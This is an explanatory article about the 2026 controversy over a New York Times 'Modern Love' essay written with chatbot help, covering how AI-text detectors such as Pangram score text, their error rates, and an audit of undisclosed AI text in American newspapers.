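# The New York Times "Modern Love" essay written with AI help

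## The column, its contributors and the software that looks for AI text

"Modern Love" is a weekly column of personal essays in The New York Times. In November 2025 it published an essay by the Canadian writer Kate Gilgan about losing custody of her son. Four months later, Becky Tuch of Lit Mag News wrote on X that the piece read like AI text. Gilgan then told The Atlantic that she had used several chatbots while writing it, but said she had not pasted their language into it. By her account, the essay is AI-assisted, meaning that a person wrote it and used chatbots for ideas, feedback or editing. Nobody has established whether any of the wording is AI-generated, meaning produced by a language model.

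### A column with very long odds

Daniel Jones has edited "Modern Love" since it began in 2004, according to his publisher's page, *Daniel Jones* (Hachette Book Group). Jones told Oprea, who interviewed him for Business Review, that he and his wife had each edited a book of essays about relationships, hers by women and his by men. The Times's Style editor read both and offered the couple a weekly slot, which he wanted but she didn't.

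The essays come from writers outside the paper's staff. Jones commissioned the first batch, then the column printed an email address, and within a month it was receiving more than enough writing to fill the space. WKNO FM (2019) reported more than 670 columns in thirteen years and some 80,000 submissions, so fewer than one essay in a hundred was published. An older profile in UVA Magazine put submissions at about 5,000 a year. By October 2024 the column was receiving about 10,000 a year and had received 200,000 in all, according to RNZ's *New York Times 'Modern Love' editor on what he learned* (2024). These round numbers don't quite agree, since going from 80,000 to 200,000 in seven years would take some 17,000 submissions a year. If the column runs one essay a week and receives 10,000 a year, it publishes about one in 190.

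Modern Love essays have led to at least 37 book deals, according to UVA Magazine, and the column has also become a podcast and a television series. RNZ reported that more than 75 million people have opened its piece on 36 questions that are supposed to make strangers fall in love.

*Call for Submissions* (Gassman, 2026), a blog post from June 2026, reproduces the column's submission rules. Essays should be 1,500 to 1,700 words long and ideally spring from a central dilemma in the writer's life. They must be entirely true, with no pseudonyms, composite characters or invented scenes, and must not have appeared anywhere before, even on a personal blog. The column takes submissions from March to June and from September to December, and deletes anything sent in other months without reading it.

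Jones then edits the chosen essays in consultation with their writers. In April 2018, he accepted Caren Chesler's "Alexa? Please Ignore My Husband," three months after she had sent it. The Write Life printed part of his acceptance note, in which he said he liked the piece, told her it needed another 250 words to fill the space, and pointed to a place that could use an explanation. A published "Modern Love" essay may therefore carry an editor's habits as well as its author's. When Tuch's accusation spread, Ann Bauer, another contributor, replied that Gilgan's essay sounded to her like the column's normal style. Dupré quoted her comment in *New York Times Accused of Running AI-Generated Article*: "I've been edited by him and I recognize the style." Bauer added that the essay could still be AI.

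Gassman's copy also bars writers from submitting material that contains anything "generated, modified or enhanced" by generative AI tools, or that they have put into such a tool. The wording is nearly the same as in an email that the Times sent to its freelancers in May 2026, according to Dupré. Qwoted's listing *Personal Essays (Love, Relationships)* (November 2023) gives the same submission rules almost word for word but doesn't mention AI. The Times added the ban at some point in the two and a half years between those copies. Gilgan's essay appeared in that period, but the copies don't show whether the rule was in force when she submitted it.

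### Four ways in for a chatbot

A writer can use a chatbot for an essay like this in four ways. The mildest is to ask for advice, such as what the editor of "Modern Love" likes or how the column's essays tend to end. The chatbot neither sees nor writes any of the essay. (Writers could get such advice before chatbots, and the column's own rules link to a document of Jones's tips that somebody compiled from the column's Facebook page.) The second is to ask for comments on a draft. The chatbot might reply that the third paragraph wanders, and the writer fixes the paragraph herself. The third is to have the chatbot reword her sentences, which can mean anything from correcting a comma to rewriting every line. The fourth is to have it write whole passages from an instruction.

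The column's current rule forbids even minor kinds of AI help. It covers material that a writer has put into an AI tool, so a writer cannot paste in a draft for comments, even if they then ignore the comments. The rule seems to allow only advice that involves none of the writer's own text.

According to The Atlantic's report, quoted in Livingstone's *AI in The New York Times “Modern Love” Column*, Gilgan used at least five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, for tasks such as keeping a paragraph on topic or maintaining a theme. A chatbot asked to keep a paragraph on topic may comment on it or write a finished replacement, so help that sounds like feedback on a draft can also supply new text. Whose wording is published depends on what the writer does next.

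When AI rewords a person's text, it is hard to separate "AI-assisted" from "AI-generated." An OpenAI study found that two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT ask it to change text the user supplies, according to Pangram, which makes the commercial AI detector in most of the cases that follow. Pangram distinguishes two kinds of joint authorship. If a person writes half a restaurant review and ChatGPT adds the rest, one could label each sentence by its author. If a person writes a short review and ChatGPT expands it, one can't, because the ideas are the person's and the phrasing is largely ChatGPT's.

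### How a detector reaches its verdict

An AI detector is software that estimates whether a language model produced a text, using only the text itself and not drafts, chat logs or the writer's account of events. The detector most relevant here is Pangram. According to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), Max Spero and Bradley Emi founded the company behind it in 2023, and by August 2026 Pangram was popular among journalists and had a partnership with the newsletter platform Substack. The Decoder reported that its monthly users rose from 2,700 in June 2025 to 120,000 a year later.

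Pangram's software is built around a classifier, a program that learns to sort things into categories from examples that are already labeled. Emi and Spero's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes the training. The developers start with texts that people wrote, and for each one a language model writes a "mirror", a machine text with closely matching content. A human review of a restaurant, for example, is paired with a machine review of much the same restaurant, so that the subject matter doesn't reveal which is which. The classifier trains on both sets of texts until it can tell them apart.

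The classifier can easily tell the human text from the AI text in most pairs, and mirroring tens of millions of human texts would cost far too much. So the developers run the half-trained classifier over a large pool of human writing and pick out the texts it wrongly labels as AI. They have a language model mirror those, add both versions to the training set, and train the classifier again. Later rounds therefore concentrate on human writing that resembles AI text.

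The classifier neither receives nor produces a list of suspicious phrases, but some of what it can detect is visible to readers. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) counted words in text that language models had edited and found "notably" about 27 times as often as in human writing, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. The study's 14 general measures of style don't capture these words, but a classifier that works on the raw text has access to them.

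Version 3 of Pangram added training on edited text. The company had three language models revise human-written news, reviews, web articles and stories under 303 different instructions, such as "Make this more descriptive". It measured how much each revision differed from the original in content and phrasing, on a scale from 0 (untouched human text) to 1 (fully machine-written text), and trained the classifier to predict that number from the revised text alone. In a demonstration by Pangram, ChatGPT revised a paragraph that a person had written about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro. Asking it to clean up the paragraph for a literary journal resulted in a score of 0.52 and the label "lightly edited". Asking for more "vibrant" language resulted in 0.79 and "moderately edited", and asking for a rewrite in Ishiguro's style resulted in 0.89 and a label of fully AI.

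*Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of the detector released two months before the accusation against Gilgan. The program divides a long text into overlapping windows of a fixed size and scores each one. Where a score is uncertain or neighbouring windows disagree, it uses smaller windows to look for where the authorship changes. It then spreads the scores over the sentences and joins neighbouring sentences with similar scores into longer spans. The shortest stretch it can resolve is about 75 words, so Pangram cannot tell who wrote a particular sentence. A "Modern Love" essay contains only about twenty stretches of that length.

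Turnitin (2023), whose software checks student papers, describes a similar design. The program divides a paper into overlapping segments of a few hundred words so that each sentence appears in context. It gives every sentence a score between 0 and 1, and averages the segments to estimate how much of the paper is AI text.

The last step turns the scores into a label or a percentage. In a sample result from Pangram's *Inference API*, the documentation for programmers, seven of the ten segments are classed as AI, two as AI-assisted and one as human. The program reports these as fractions of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and labels the whole text "Mixed".

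The software's makers choose the cut-offs between segment labels. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) rescales the score to make it easier to read and sets the boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The Ishiguro paragraph was labelled "lightly edited" in version 3.0 with a score of 0.52, but on the new scale 0.52 means "moderately AI-assisted", so a score from one version can't be read against the other's boundaries.

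### What "60 percent AI" means

In recent versions of Pangram, the percentage is a share of the text. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) explains that 30 percent on a ten-page paper means roughly three pages have the patterns of machine writing, so 60 percent would mean about six. The guide counts AI-assisted passages along with AI-generated ones. Someone could truthfully report the ten-segment result above as 70 percent or 90 percent, depending on whether they included the AI-assisted segments.

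GPTZero, a rival product, reports the same figure as a probability. Its guide *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results* says that a result of 6 percent AI does not mean that 6 percent of the document is AI text. In the company's example, a human article polished by ChatGPT, the program gave a 4 percent chance that the text was wholly AI, 57 percent that it was a mixture and 39 percent that it was wholly human. A GPTZero result of "60 percent AI" would therefore be a moderately confident guess about the manuscript as a whole.

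Some companies have switched from one meaning to the other. An older version of Gillham's *Is That Text AI or Not*, a guide from the detector company Originality.ai, says that "60% Original" expresses the model's confidence that a person wrote the text, and that this score is a correct result for entirely human work. The current version presents the score as the percentage of AI involvement in the text. Pangram made a similar change with version 3, when it told customers to replace the old averaged likelihoods with the new fractions.

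The change affects how to read the newspaper audit, the largest study in this story. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used version 2, which gave each article a likelihood from 0 to 100 percent and one of three labels: human-written, mixed or AI-generated. "Mixed" meant that the program classed some segments as human and others as AI. The researchers note that this label does not show what part AI played in the writing.

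A percentage can also hide how heavy the editing was. *MixDetect* (2026) presents an experimental detector that estimates whether AI editing touched each word and how strongly, then multiplies the two estimates. An essay in which a chatbot lightly retouched every sentence might get the same overall score as one in which it replaced two paragraphs outright.

### False positives and false negatives

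A false positive is human writing that a detector labels as AI text, and a false negative is AI text that it fails to flag. In an invented example, an editor receives 1,000 submissions, 900 by people working alone and 100 straight from a chatbot, and the detector flags 9 of the first group and 95 of the second. The false positive rate is 9 out of 900, or 1 percent, and the false negative rate is 5 out of 100, or 5 percent. Of the 104 flagged essays, 9, or about one in twelve, are by people working alone. If fewer of the submissions had come from chatbots, that share would be larger, even with the same detector. How often real detectors err became a separate dispute later in 2026.

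Detector makers usually treat a false positive, where human writing is labelled AI, as worse than a false negative. Emi and colleagues tuned Pangram 3.1 to make false positives five times less likely than false negatives, and GPTZero leans towards "human" when its program is unsure. Testers also have to decide how to count a verdict of "Mixed". Epoch AI, a research group, compared three detectors on passages written entirely by humans or entirely by machines, and counted a machine-written passage as detected only if the verdict was "AI", not "Mixed".

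AI-assisted writing fits these definitions badly. A verdict of "AI" is a false positive if the writer read a chatbot's comments and then composed every sentence herself, but it may be correct if she accepted the chatbot's rewording of her paragraphs, depending on how much rewording one allows. Gillham's older guide counts a human text as human if AI editing changed less than about 5 percent of it, and counts a heavily edited one as AI-generated. Originality.ai at the time sold one model that allowed light AI editing and another that allowed none, so a customer could change the verdict on an essay by switching models.

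## November 2025 to March 2026: the essay, the accusation and The Atlantic's report

Gilgan's essay, "I Was Deemed Unfit to Be a Mother," describes how she lost custody of her young son because of her alcoholism. When he was twelve and she was already sober, he told her that he didn't love her and didn't want to see her again. The essay then describes her recovery.

Accounts differ on when the Times published the essay. Dupré, who covered the case for the technology site Futurism, gave November 2025 in her first article but October in her April 2026 interview, *We Talked to a Writer Accused of Publishing An AI-Generated Essay*. November is very likely right. Landymore's *Study*, another Futurism article, also gives November, and so does Defector's *Why Would You Ask AI To Tell The Story*, even though its critic was responding to Dupré's interview.

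### Tuch's post and the replies

On Sunday 22 March 2026, Becky Tuch posted a screenshot of part of the essay on X. Her newsletter for writers, Lit Mag News, covers new and closing literary magazines and gives advice on submitting work, and its *Back in the Lit Mag Groove!* discusses AI "witch hunts". She wrote that she didn't want to accuse writers falsely, but that "this reads EXACTLY like AI slop", meaning poor-quality AI output. She said it made her sad to see it in a column that is so hard to get into.

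The passage in the screenshot is 65 words long. It begins by describing the son's feelings towards his mother as "Not hate. Not anger. Just the flat finality" of an exhausted heart. Gilgan says she then stopped fighting, adding, "I didn't give up. I shifted." She no longer tried to prove her love with "court documents and supervised visits and legal bills" or to make her son see that she had changed. Instead, she worked on actually changing.

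Three days before Tuch's post, Hachette Book Group cancelled the American release of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl*, a day after The New York Times showed the publisher evidence that the book was AI-generated (The Washington Times, 2026). Ballard denied using AI and said an editor she hired had used it, according to Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026).

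Many people replied to Tuch, and Dupré collected some of the replies. Some agreed that the passage was pure slop, while others thought it read like any other "Modern Love" essay. The latter included Ann Bauer, the contributor who thought the style came from Daniel Jones's editing. Dennis Hogan, an editor at Public Books, objected to accusing writers of AI use without evidence, which he called "a pretty bad road to go down". His objection would stand even if Tuch turned out to be right.

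Dupré's first article appeared that week. "Nothing is proven," she wrote, describing the whole dispute as conjecture based on the writing itself. Some people had posted results from AI detectors, which she advised readers to treat with great caution. She had asked Gilgan for comment and received no answer.

The Times did answer, and Dupré added its statement to the article. The paper said that its journalism "is inherently a human endeavor" and that it was "consistently assessing best practices for our newsroom". It also referred her to its AI policy and its ethics handbook, which requires human oversight of any use of AI, and disclosure where "we make substantial use of generative AI". None of the sentences Dupré quoted mentions Gilgan's essay. Gilgan was an outside contributor, and it isn't obvious that a rule about what "we" do in the newsroom covers a guest writer's use of a chatbot.

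### The style of the passage

Tuch's case rested on how the passage sounds. Among other things, readers noticed contrasts in which the writer rejects one or more descriptions before giving the right one, such as "Not hate. Not anger. Just the flat finality" and "I didn't give up. I shifted." Dupré pointed out that a guide by Wikipedia's editors lists such parallel phrasing as typical of chatbots.

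She also mentioned the rule of three, the principle that things are more satisfying and easier to remember in groups of three. Language models use it heavily. Tuch's excerpt has three feelings, two of them rejected, and three legal burdens. It ends with three sentences that begin "I stopped", "I stopped" and "I started". According to Dupré, the rest of the essay has plenty more threes.

People used both devices long before chatbots did, as Dupré also wrote, so the relevant questions are how often they appear and whether they serve a purpose. *Not X, but When* (2026) examined the same kind of contrast in Mandarin and found that language models use it more densely than people do. For the study, Claude sorted the examples by whether the context gave any reason to reject the first alternative, and the sorting was then audited. Of 33 human examples, 63.6 percent had such a reason and 33.3 percent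 were optional, compared with 45.9 percent and 52.8 percent of the examples in the models' answers.

Gilgan's contrasts do fairly well on this test. A reader who has just learned what the boy said to his mother might well assume that he hated her, and "not hate" rules that out. "I didn't give up" comes right after she says she stopped fighting, which sounds like giving up. But this is only weak evidence in her favour, since nearly half of the models' contrasts passed too.

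Counting such phrases works better on a large body of text than on one short passage. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examines "rather than" in research papers on language processing. It compares papers from 2019, before many researchers wrote with chatbots, with papers from 2026 and with papers that language models wrote from the same titles and abstracts. The comparison can show that a field's writing has changed, but not who wrote a particular sentence, because "rather than" is also ordinary English. Tuch's excerpt is also limited as evidence because she chose it for looking suspicious and it makes up about 4 percent of an essay of the usual length.

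Livingstone, who writes personal essays herself, also noticed that Gilgan hurries past the moment when her son rejects her and describes her recovery only in general terms. Gilgan writes that she "started showing up in quiet, invisible ways", but never quite makes clear what they were. Livingstone thought the strongest parts were the specific ones, such as the "Franklin the Turtle" books that Gilgan read to her son, because a language model couldn't have known about them. She suspected that Gilgan had turned to AI at the most painful points.

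That is a good criticism of the essay but a weaker argument about who wrote it. Many people write vaguely about things that hurt, and Livingstone says her own first drafts rarely go deep enough. She also acknowledges that "Modern Love" essays typically squeeze decades into 1,500 words. She wrote after The Atlantic had reported Gilgan's use of chatbots, so she already knew AI was involved when she looked for signs of it.

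Bauer's explanation deserves some weight because Jones had edited her own work. One could test it by comparing Gilgan's essay with columns Jones edited before ChatGPT existed. There is some evidence that human editing can make a text look more like AI writing. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran detectors on 135,389 pairs of academic texts, before and after professional editing, and some detectors were more likely to label the edited version as AI text. But both Bauer's and Tuch's explanations could be true. Gilgan later said she had asked chatbots what Jones looks for, and a chatbot that helps a writer sound like "Modern Love" would push her towards the style Bauer recognised.

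Landymore suggested another possibility, that a writer who constantly consults chatbots may pick up their style. If so, the essayist could have written every sentence herself and still sounded like a chatbot.

### How well readers recognise AI text

Most people are bad at recognising AI writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicious reviews on Amazon, summarises the earlier research. In six experiments, 4,600 participants judged whether a person or a language model had written self-descriptions, and they were right 50 to 52 percent of the time. In another study, which used text from the older model GPT-3, training raised accuracy to only about 55 percent. With poetry, readers were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and they rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

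Professional knowledge of a subject doesn't seem to help much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, includes one in which 63 university lecturers read passages resembling German theses. They recognised 57 percent of the AI passages and 64 percent of the human ones. In another study, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't tell whether answers to newspaper readers' mental-health questions came from an expert or a model.

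Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* that people who regularly use chatbots for writing are much better at recognising AI-written text. Russell and Karpinska also worked on the newspaper audit. The researchers took 150 human-written articles from eight American publications, including The New York Times, and had a language model write a counterpart to each from its title, subtitle, intended length and place of publication. Hired readers then labelled each article as human-written or AI-generated, one at a time and in random order, and explained their choices.

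Four of the readers either didn't use language models or didn't use them for writing. They caught 57 percent of the AI articles in the first batch but also labeled about half of the human ones as AI, so they did only slightly better than chance. Even so, they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The other five often used language models for writing or editing, and their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, an AI article that they took for human. The vote was just as accurate when the researchers had the AI text paraphrased to disguise it.

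This result gives only some support to people who trust their own sense of whether AI wrote something, because a vote among five readers is much more reliable than one reader. Individually, the five readers mislabelled between 1.3 and 12 percent of the human articles, or 5.6 percent on average, and one caught only 59 percent of the AI articles. A reader with the average error rate of 5.6 percent would wrongly flag about three of the 52 "Modern Love" essays in a year if people had written them all unaided. Tuch was one reader, and the others who agreed with her had already seen her verdict.

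The test was also easier than the question about Gilgan, because Russell and colleagues used articles written entirely by humans or entirely by AI models from 2024, and their readers saw the whole text. The most common clue was vocabulary, such as "crucial" and "testament", followed by formulaic structure and how original the piece seemed. Tuch's excerpt contains none of the researchers' example words, so readers have mostly its structure to judge by.

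*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* reports that a simple classifier correctly distinguished human text from AI-generated text 93 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 70 percent when it had to distinguish human text from text that a model had only edited, where guessing would give 50 percent. If Gilgan used chatbots only as editors, general measures of style would be less reliable for her essay than for one a chatbot had written.

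### Five detector results

The Atlantic published Vauhini Vara's report around Wednesday 25 March. RealClearBooks' *How AI Is Creeping Into The New York Times* reprinted its first paragraph on Thursday 26 March. Vara, a novelist and journalist, had heard about the Modern Love essay from Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University who studies AI and language. According to the university's *Faculty Research Featured in The New Yorker*, Vara had drawn on his research for an essay on how readers respond to AI-assisted fiction.

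Chakrabarty commented on Tuch's post, then ran the whole column through Pangram, which estimated that more than 60 percent of it was AI-generated. Vara tried four more detectors. Two flagged 30 percent of the essay as likely AI-generated, one found no AI, and one suspected AI but gave no percentage. A commenter quoted Vara's paragraph about the detectors under *How AI Is Creeping Into The New York Times*, a post by silence7 on the forum site Lemmy.

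Another commenter asked how anyone could use results that range from 0 to 60 percent. Some of that range may come from error, but some could come from differences in what the detectors count. Pangram's 60 percent would be 900 words or more of a "Modern Love" essay, and can include passages that are only AI-assisted. A detector designed to ignore light editing could report 0 percent for the same essay, and both programs would be working as intended. Vara's paragraph doesn't name the other four tools, so readers couldn't look up what their numbers meant.

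According to an August Semafor analysis quoted in beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026), Pangram labels a piece "AI" only if it finds that more than 80 percent of the text is AI-generated. By that rule, the essay's score of a little over 60 indicates some mixture of human and AI writing rather than AI text.

Four of the five programs flagged possible AI use, which is stronger evidence than a flag from one program. But they all analyzed the same printed text, after Jones had worked on it, and the same phrases could have triggered several of them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests.

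Nor do the results separate the two explanations that matter most here, which are that a chatbot wrote some passages or that it edited Gilgan's. In the validation test for *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, the better version of EditLens, a detector built to recognise AI editing, told edited text from purely human text correctly 93 percent of the time. When the choice was between AI-edited and AI-generated text, its accuracy fell to 78 percent, and another version managed only 66. Detectors of this kind are better at noticing that a model has touched a text than at working out what it did. (The simple classifier was good at the second task, with 93 percent, but poor at the first.)

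The Pangram score is a reason to think that some of the essay's wording came from a chatbot, directly or through editing, but it doesn't measure how much. Pangram also can't judge Tuch's excerpt separately, because the excerpt is 65 words long and Pangram needs roughly 75 to tell one author from another.

### What Gilgan told The Atlantic

Gilgan hadn't answered Dupré, but she did answer Vara. In a passage that Livingstone quotes, Gilgan denied pasting any of a chatbot's wording into the essay, but said she had turned to AI for "inspiration and guidance and correction". Vara lists the products as ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Gilgan gave the modest examples already mentioned, such as keeping a paragraph on topic. Landymore quotes another part of Vara's report, in which Gilgan said she had used AI "as a collaborative editor and not as a content generator".

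Gilgan's admission in this statement that she used five chatbots is stronger evidence than her denial. She had little to gain by admitting it while people were accusing her of using them, so there is no good reason to doubt it. Her denial may well have been true, but a guilty writer would be expected to make it too, and readers had only her word for it.

The denial is also fairly narrow. A writer can use a chatbot's sentence without copying and pasting it, by retyping it or writing something very close. "Correction" is a broad word too, and a writer who keeps a chatbot's rewording of her paragraph might honestly consider it her own edited work. Gilgan's account and Pangram's score could therefore both be right, but they would conflict if a chatbot had composed the flagged passages from scratch.

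Other writers drew the line between AI editing and AI writing in different places. Landymore called the difference between an editor and a content generator a thin one, and took the report as evidence that Tuch had been at least partly right, then discussed AI text in major newspapers more widely. Livingstone said that the essay "appears to be at least partly AI generated". CJR (2026) reported in April that parts of it "appeared to have been generated by AI", and included Gilgan's own description. The critic at Defector didn't believe her, mainly because of how the essay reads, so that judgment has the same weaknesses as other arguments from style.

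Dupré insisted in March that nothing was proven, but wrote in April that readers had been right to be suspicious, since AI did have "a prominent hand" in the piece. That is fair if they suspected only that Gilgan had used AI. But calling the essay "AI slop" suggests that a machine had written it, and Gilgan's admission doesn't establish that.

By the end of March, Gilgan's own statement had established that the essay was AI-assisted. The style of the passage had given people little more than a reason to ask her. The detector results made it more likely that some machine wording had been published, but they varied too much to show how much. Her drafts and chat logs would be far better evidence, because they could show what a paragraph looked like before she gave it to a chatbot, what the chatbot sent back, and which words she kept.

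## How much AI text American newspapers were printing by 2025

After discussing Gilgan's essay, Landymore wrote in Futurism in March 2026 that the odds "seem very high indeed" that The New York Times and other major outlets had published AI-generated articles, knowingly or not. His article's headline, "Study: New York Times Has Published Extensive AI-Generated Articles," was stronger.

The study is the newspaper audit by Russell and colleagues, who posted it in October 2025, a month before Gilgan's essay came out. Landymore, who wrote about the audit while it was still a preprint, thought that controversies like the one over her essay had inspired it, though the audit came first. Russell and colleagues published it in July 2026 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting.

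### What the researchers collected

The researchers started from a list of 6,175 American newspaper web addresses. They kept the 1,528 papers they could reach that had a working RSS feed, a file listing a website's newest articles. About twice a week between 15 June and 15 September 2025, their program downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each paper. For some papers, including The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, they took articles from the ProQuest database instead. This gave them 186,507 articles.

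A second set, also from ProQuest, contains 44,803 opinion pieces that the Times, the Post and the Journal published between August 2022 and September 2025. A third contains about 20,000 articles by ten reporters, most of whom began their careers long before ChatGPT.

The researchers ran all three sets through Pangram and counted texts labeled either "mixed" or "AI-generated" as AI use. Below, "flagged" means either label. The researchers also counted vaguer results, such as "possibly AI" and "likely AI", as "mixed". Some of the mixed articles may therefore be ones with uncertain results, rather than ones in which the program found both human and machine passages.

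The audit also counts every article equally, regardless of how many people read it. Its results describe what newspapers publish, which can be quite different from what the average reader sees.

### A minority of small papers

Pangram flagged 9.1 percent of the 186,507 articles. It labelled 5.2 percent AI-generated and 3.9 percent mixed.

Pangram flagged 1.7 percent of articles at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3 percent at smaller papers. In the University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, Emi called this disparity worrying and suggested that the collapse of local news economies might explain it. The researchers knew the newspaper's circulation for only 55 percent of the articles, and most of those figures date from around 2019.

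The gap between small and large papers is less clear when comparing newspapers instead of articles. Pangram flagged 8.5 percent of articles at the average small paper and 5.0 percent at the average large one, but the medians were only 2.9 and 1.8 percent. Some small papers raise the average by publishing a great deal of AI text, while many others publish little or none. The comparison included only 24 large papers, and a rank-based statistical test found no significant difference.

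Much of the variation is between owners. Pangram flagged 18.3 percent of articles at Boone Newsmedia's papers and 13.4 percent at Advance Publications' papers, but less than 2 percent at those of Lee Enterprises and several other groups. Advance used AI heavily for weather reports, and its Oregon site tells readers so at the end of them. Weather had the highest rate of any topic, at 27.7 percent, followed by science and technology at 16.1 percent, while war and conflict had a rate of 4.3 percent. One paper in the set, the *Argonaut*, consisted entirely of AI-generated articles under the names of invented reporters.

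The rate was 31 percent for articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish. Machine translation could have raised this rate if Pangram mistakes translated human writing for AI text, so the researchers had a language model translate 300 English articles into twelve languages. Of the Spanish versions, 4 went from human to flagged, while 32 went from flagged to human. With the one model they tried, translation into Spanish hid AI text more often than it created a false alarm.

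### The opinion pages of three national papers

The researchers compared opinion pieces with news articles from the same summer in the Times, the Post and the Journal. Pangram flagged the opinion pieces 6.4 times as often, but the three papers differed a great deal.

| Newspaper | Opinion pieces flagged | News articles flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | 5.51% | 0.55% | 10.1 |
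| The Wall Street Journal | 4.99% | 0.74% | 6.8 |
| The New York Times | 2.94% | 1.80% | 1.6 |
| All three | 4.56% | 0.71% | 6.4 |

The Times had the lowest rate for opinion pieces and the highest for news, but both rates are based on few flagged articles. Since the combined news rate is only 0.71 percent, the Times can have supplied at most about an eighth of the 10,129 news articles, or some 1,300, of which Pangram flagged at most about two dozen. By similar arithmetic, Pangram flagged between 20 and 40 opinion pieces at the Times. With so few flagged articles, the gap between the paper's opinion rate of 2.94 percent and its news rate of 1.80 percent could well be chance, so we can infer little about the Times from the combined ratio of 6.4.

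Pangram flagged 4.56 percent of the 3,420 opinion pieces from the three papers, or about 156, and labelled 86.5 percent of those "mixed". It labelled the other 21 or so as AI-generated, which is 0.6 percent of the total.

The rise over time is clearer than the gap between sections. Pangram flagged 0.1 percent of opinion pieces at the three papers in the last months of 2022 and 3.4 percent in 2025. The share rose from 0.0 to 2.6 percent at the Times, from 0.1 to 3.4 percent at the Journal and from 0.2 to 4.3 percent at the Post.

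Guest authors wrote most of the opinion pieces flagged as AI text. Pangram's *Is AI Writing the News?* counts 428 flagged opinion pieces over the three years, by 219 of the 9,863 authors. Most of those 219 wrote for the papers only occasionally. (The University of Maryland mistakenly gives 219 as the number of articles.) Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates of flagged pieces, while the veteran columnists the researchers mention all had rates below 0.5 percent.

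Landymore took this pattern as some evidence that the detector works, because outside contributors have less oversight than staff and so are more likely to submit AI text. The pattern does lend the detector some support, since a program that flagged articles at random would have flagged columnists as often as outside contributors. But a detector might also flag the smooth, impersonal prose that officials and their press offices were writing before chatbots existed. Ruling that out requires testing it on older writing.

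### Disclosure and false claims

Readers would seldom have known that an article was AI-generated. The researchers took 100 articles classified as AI-generated, each from a different newspaper, and looked for any statement that AI had played a part. Only five of the articles had one, and all five were weather forecasts, air-quality alerts or similar items.

Of the 100 newspapers, 91 had no public policy on AI. Seven allowed it under conditions such as human review, and two, the *New York Post* and the *Michigan Daily*, banned it. Those two are in the sample because each had published an article that Pangram labelled AI-generated, so in each case either someone broke the rules or the detector was wrong.

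The researchers also checked the facts in 200 articles. Of the 100 that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, 41 contained false or invented claims, compared with 5 of the 100 labelled human-written. An article on the history of *The Advocate-Messenger* said the paper is printed five days a week, but it is printed only twice a week. In a *Suncoast News* report on a Board of Commissioners meeting, most of the quotations don't match the transcript.

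The researchers call these errors hallucinations, the usual term for things a language model makes up. But reporters also misquote people and get numbers wrong, and the check couldn't establish that AI caused the errors. Newsrooms with very few staff may also be quicker to use AI and slower to check their articles, which would account for some of the difference between 41 and 5. The difference is still large, and it gives readers a practical reason to care about the labels.

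### Checks on the detector

All these numbers depend on Pangram, whose founders, Spero and Emi, both co-wrote the study. The University of Maryland lists two more co-authors as affiliated with the company. Pangram sells an AI detector, so it benefits from a finding that AI text is common and that nobody discloses it. But Russell had found Pangram the most effective of several detectors in earlier research, so the team had a scientific reason to choose it. The researchers also released links to the articles, so anyone can repeat the count with another detector.

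Older writing provides the most useful check on Pangram's false positives. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so nearly everything newspapers printed that year should be human-written. Pangram flagged 5 of the 4,344 opinion pieces from 2022, or 0.12 percent. That is about a hundred times the 0.001 percent false positive rate the company reports for news, although some of the five may contain AI text, since the set includes December. Pangram flagged 267 of the 7,932 opinion pieces from 2025, compared with the roughly 9 false alarms expected at a rate of 0.12 percent.

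This rate can also be used to correct the raw count. If θ is the true share of AI text, *f* is the detector's false positive rate and *s* is the proportion of AI texts it catches, then the share it flags is *p* = *s*θ + *f*(1 − θ), which gives θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). For the 2025 opinion pieces, *p* is 3.37 percent. The true share is about 3.3 percent if Pangram catches every AI text and about 4.1 percent if it misses a fifth of them. So for these papers, missed texts could affect the estimate more than false alarms.

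*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies a far more elaborate version of this correction to web pages, with separate error rates for different languages, kinds of site and lengths of text. It also lets the false positive rate change after 2022. My formula above would need the same adjustment if people's own writing has become more like chatbots' since then, because a false positive rate measured on 2022 prose would be too low for 2025.

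The ten reporters' articles offer another way to test whether Pangram mistakes some people's natural style for AI. Pangram flagged almost none of their articles from before ChatGPT, then 15.7 percent in 2023, 36.1 percent in 2024 and 40.4 percent in 2025. Individual rates in 2025 ranged from 2.3 to 90.1 percent. The researchers picked these ten because Pangram had already flagged at least three recent articles by each, so the 40 percent rate can't be generalized to other reporters. But it is hard to see why a writer's natural style would suddenly trigger the detector after decades of work that didn't. None of the ten disclosed any use of AI, and none answered the researchers' emails.

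The comparison with GPTZero is less reassuring. The researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that Pangram had labelled human-written. GPTZero disagreed with 118 of the 1,000 labels. It classified 108 of the articles labelled AI-generated as human-written, and 10 of those labelled human-written as AI-generated.

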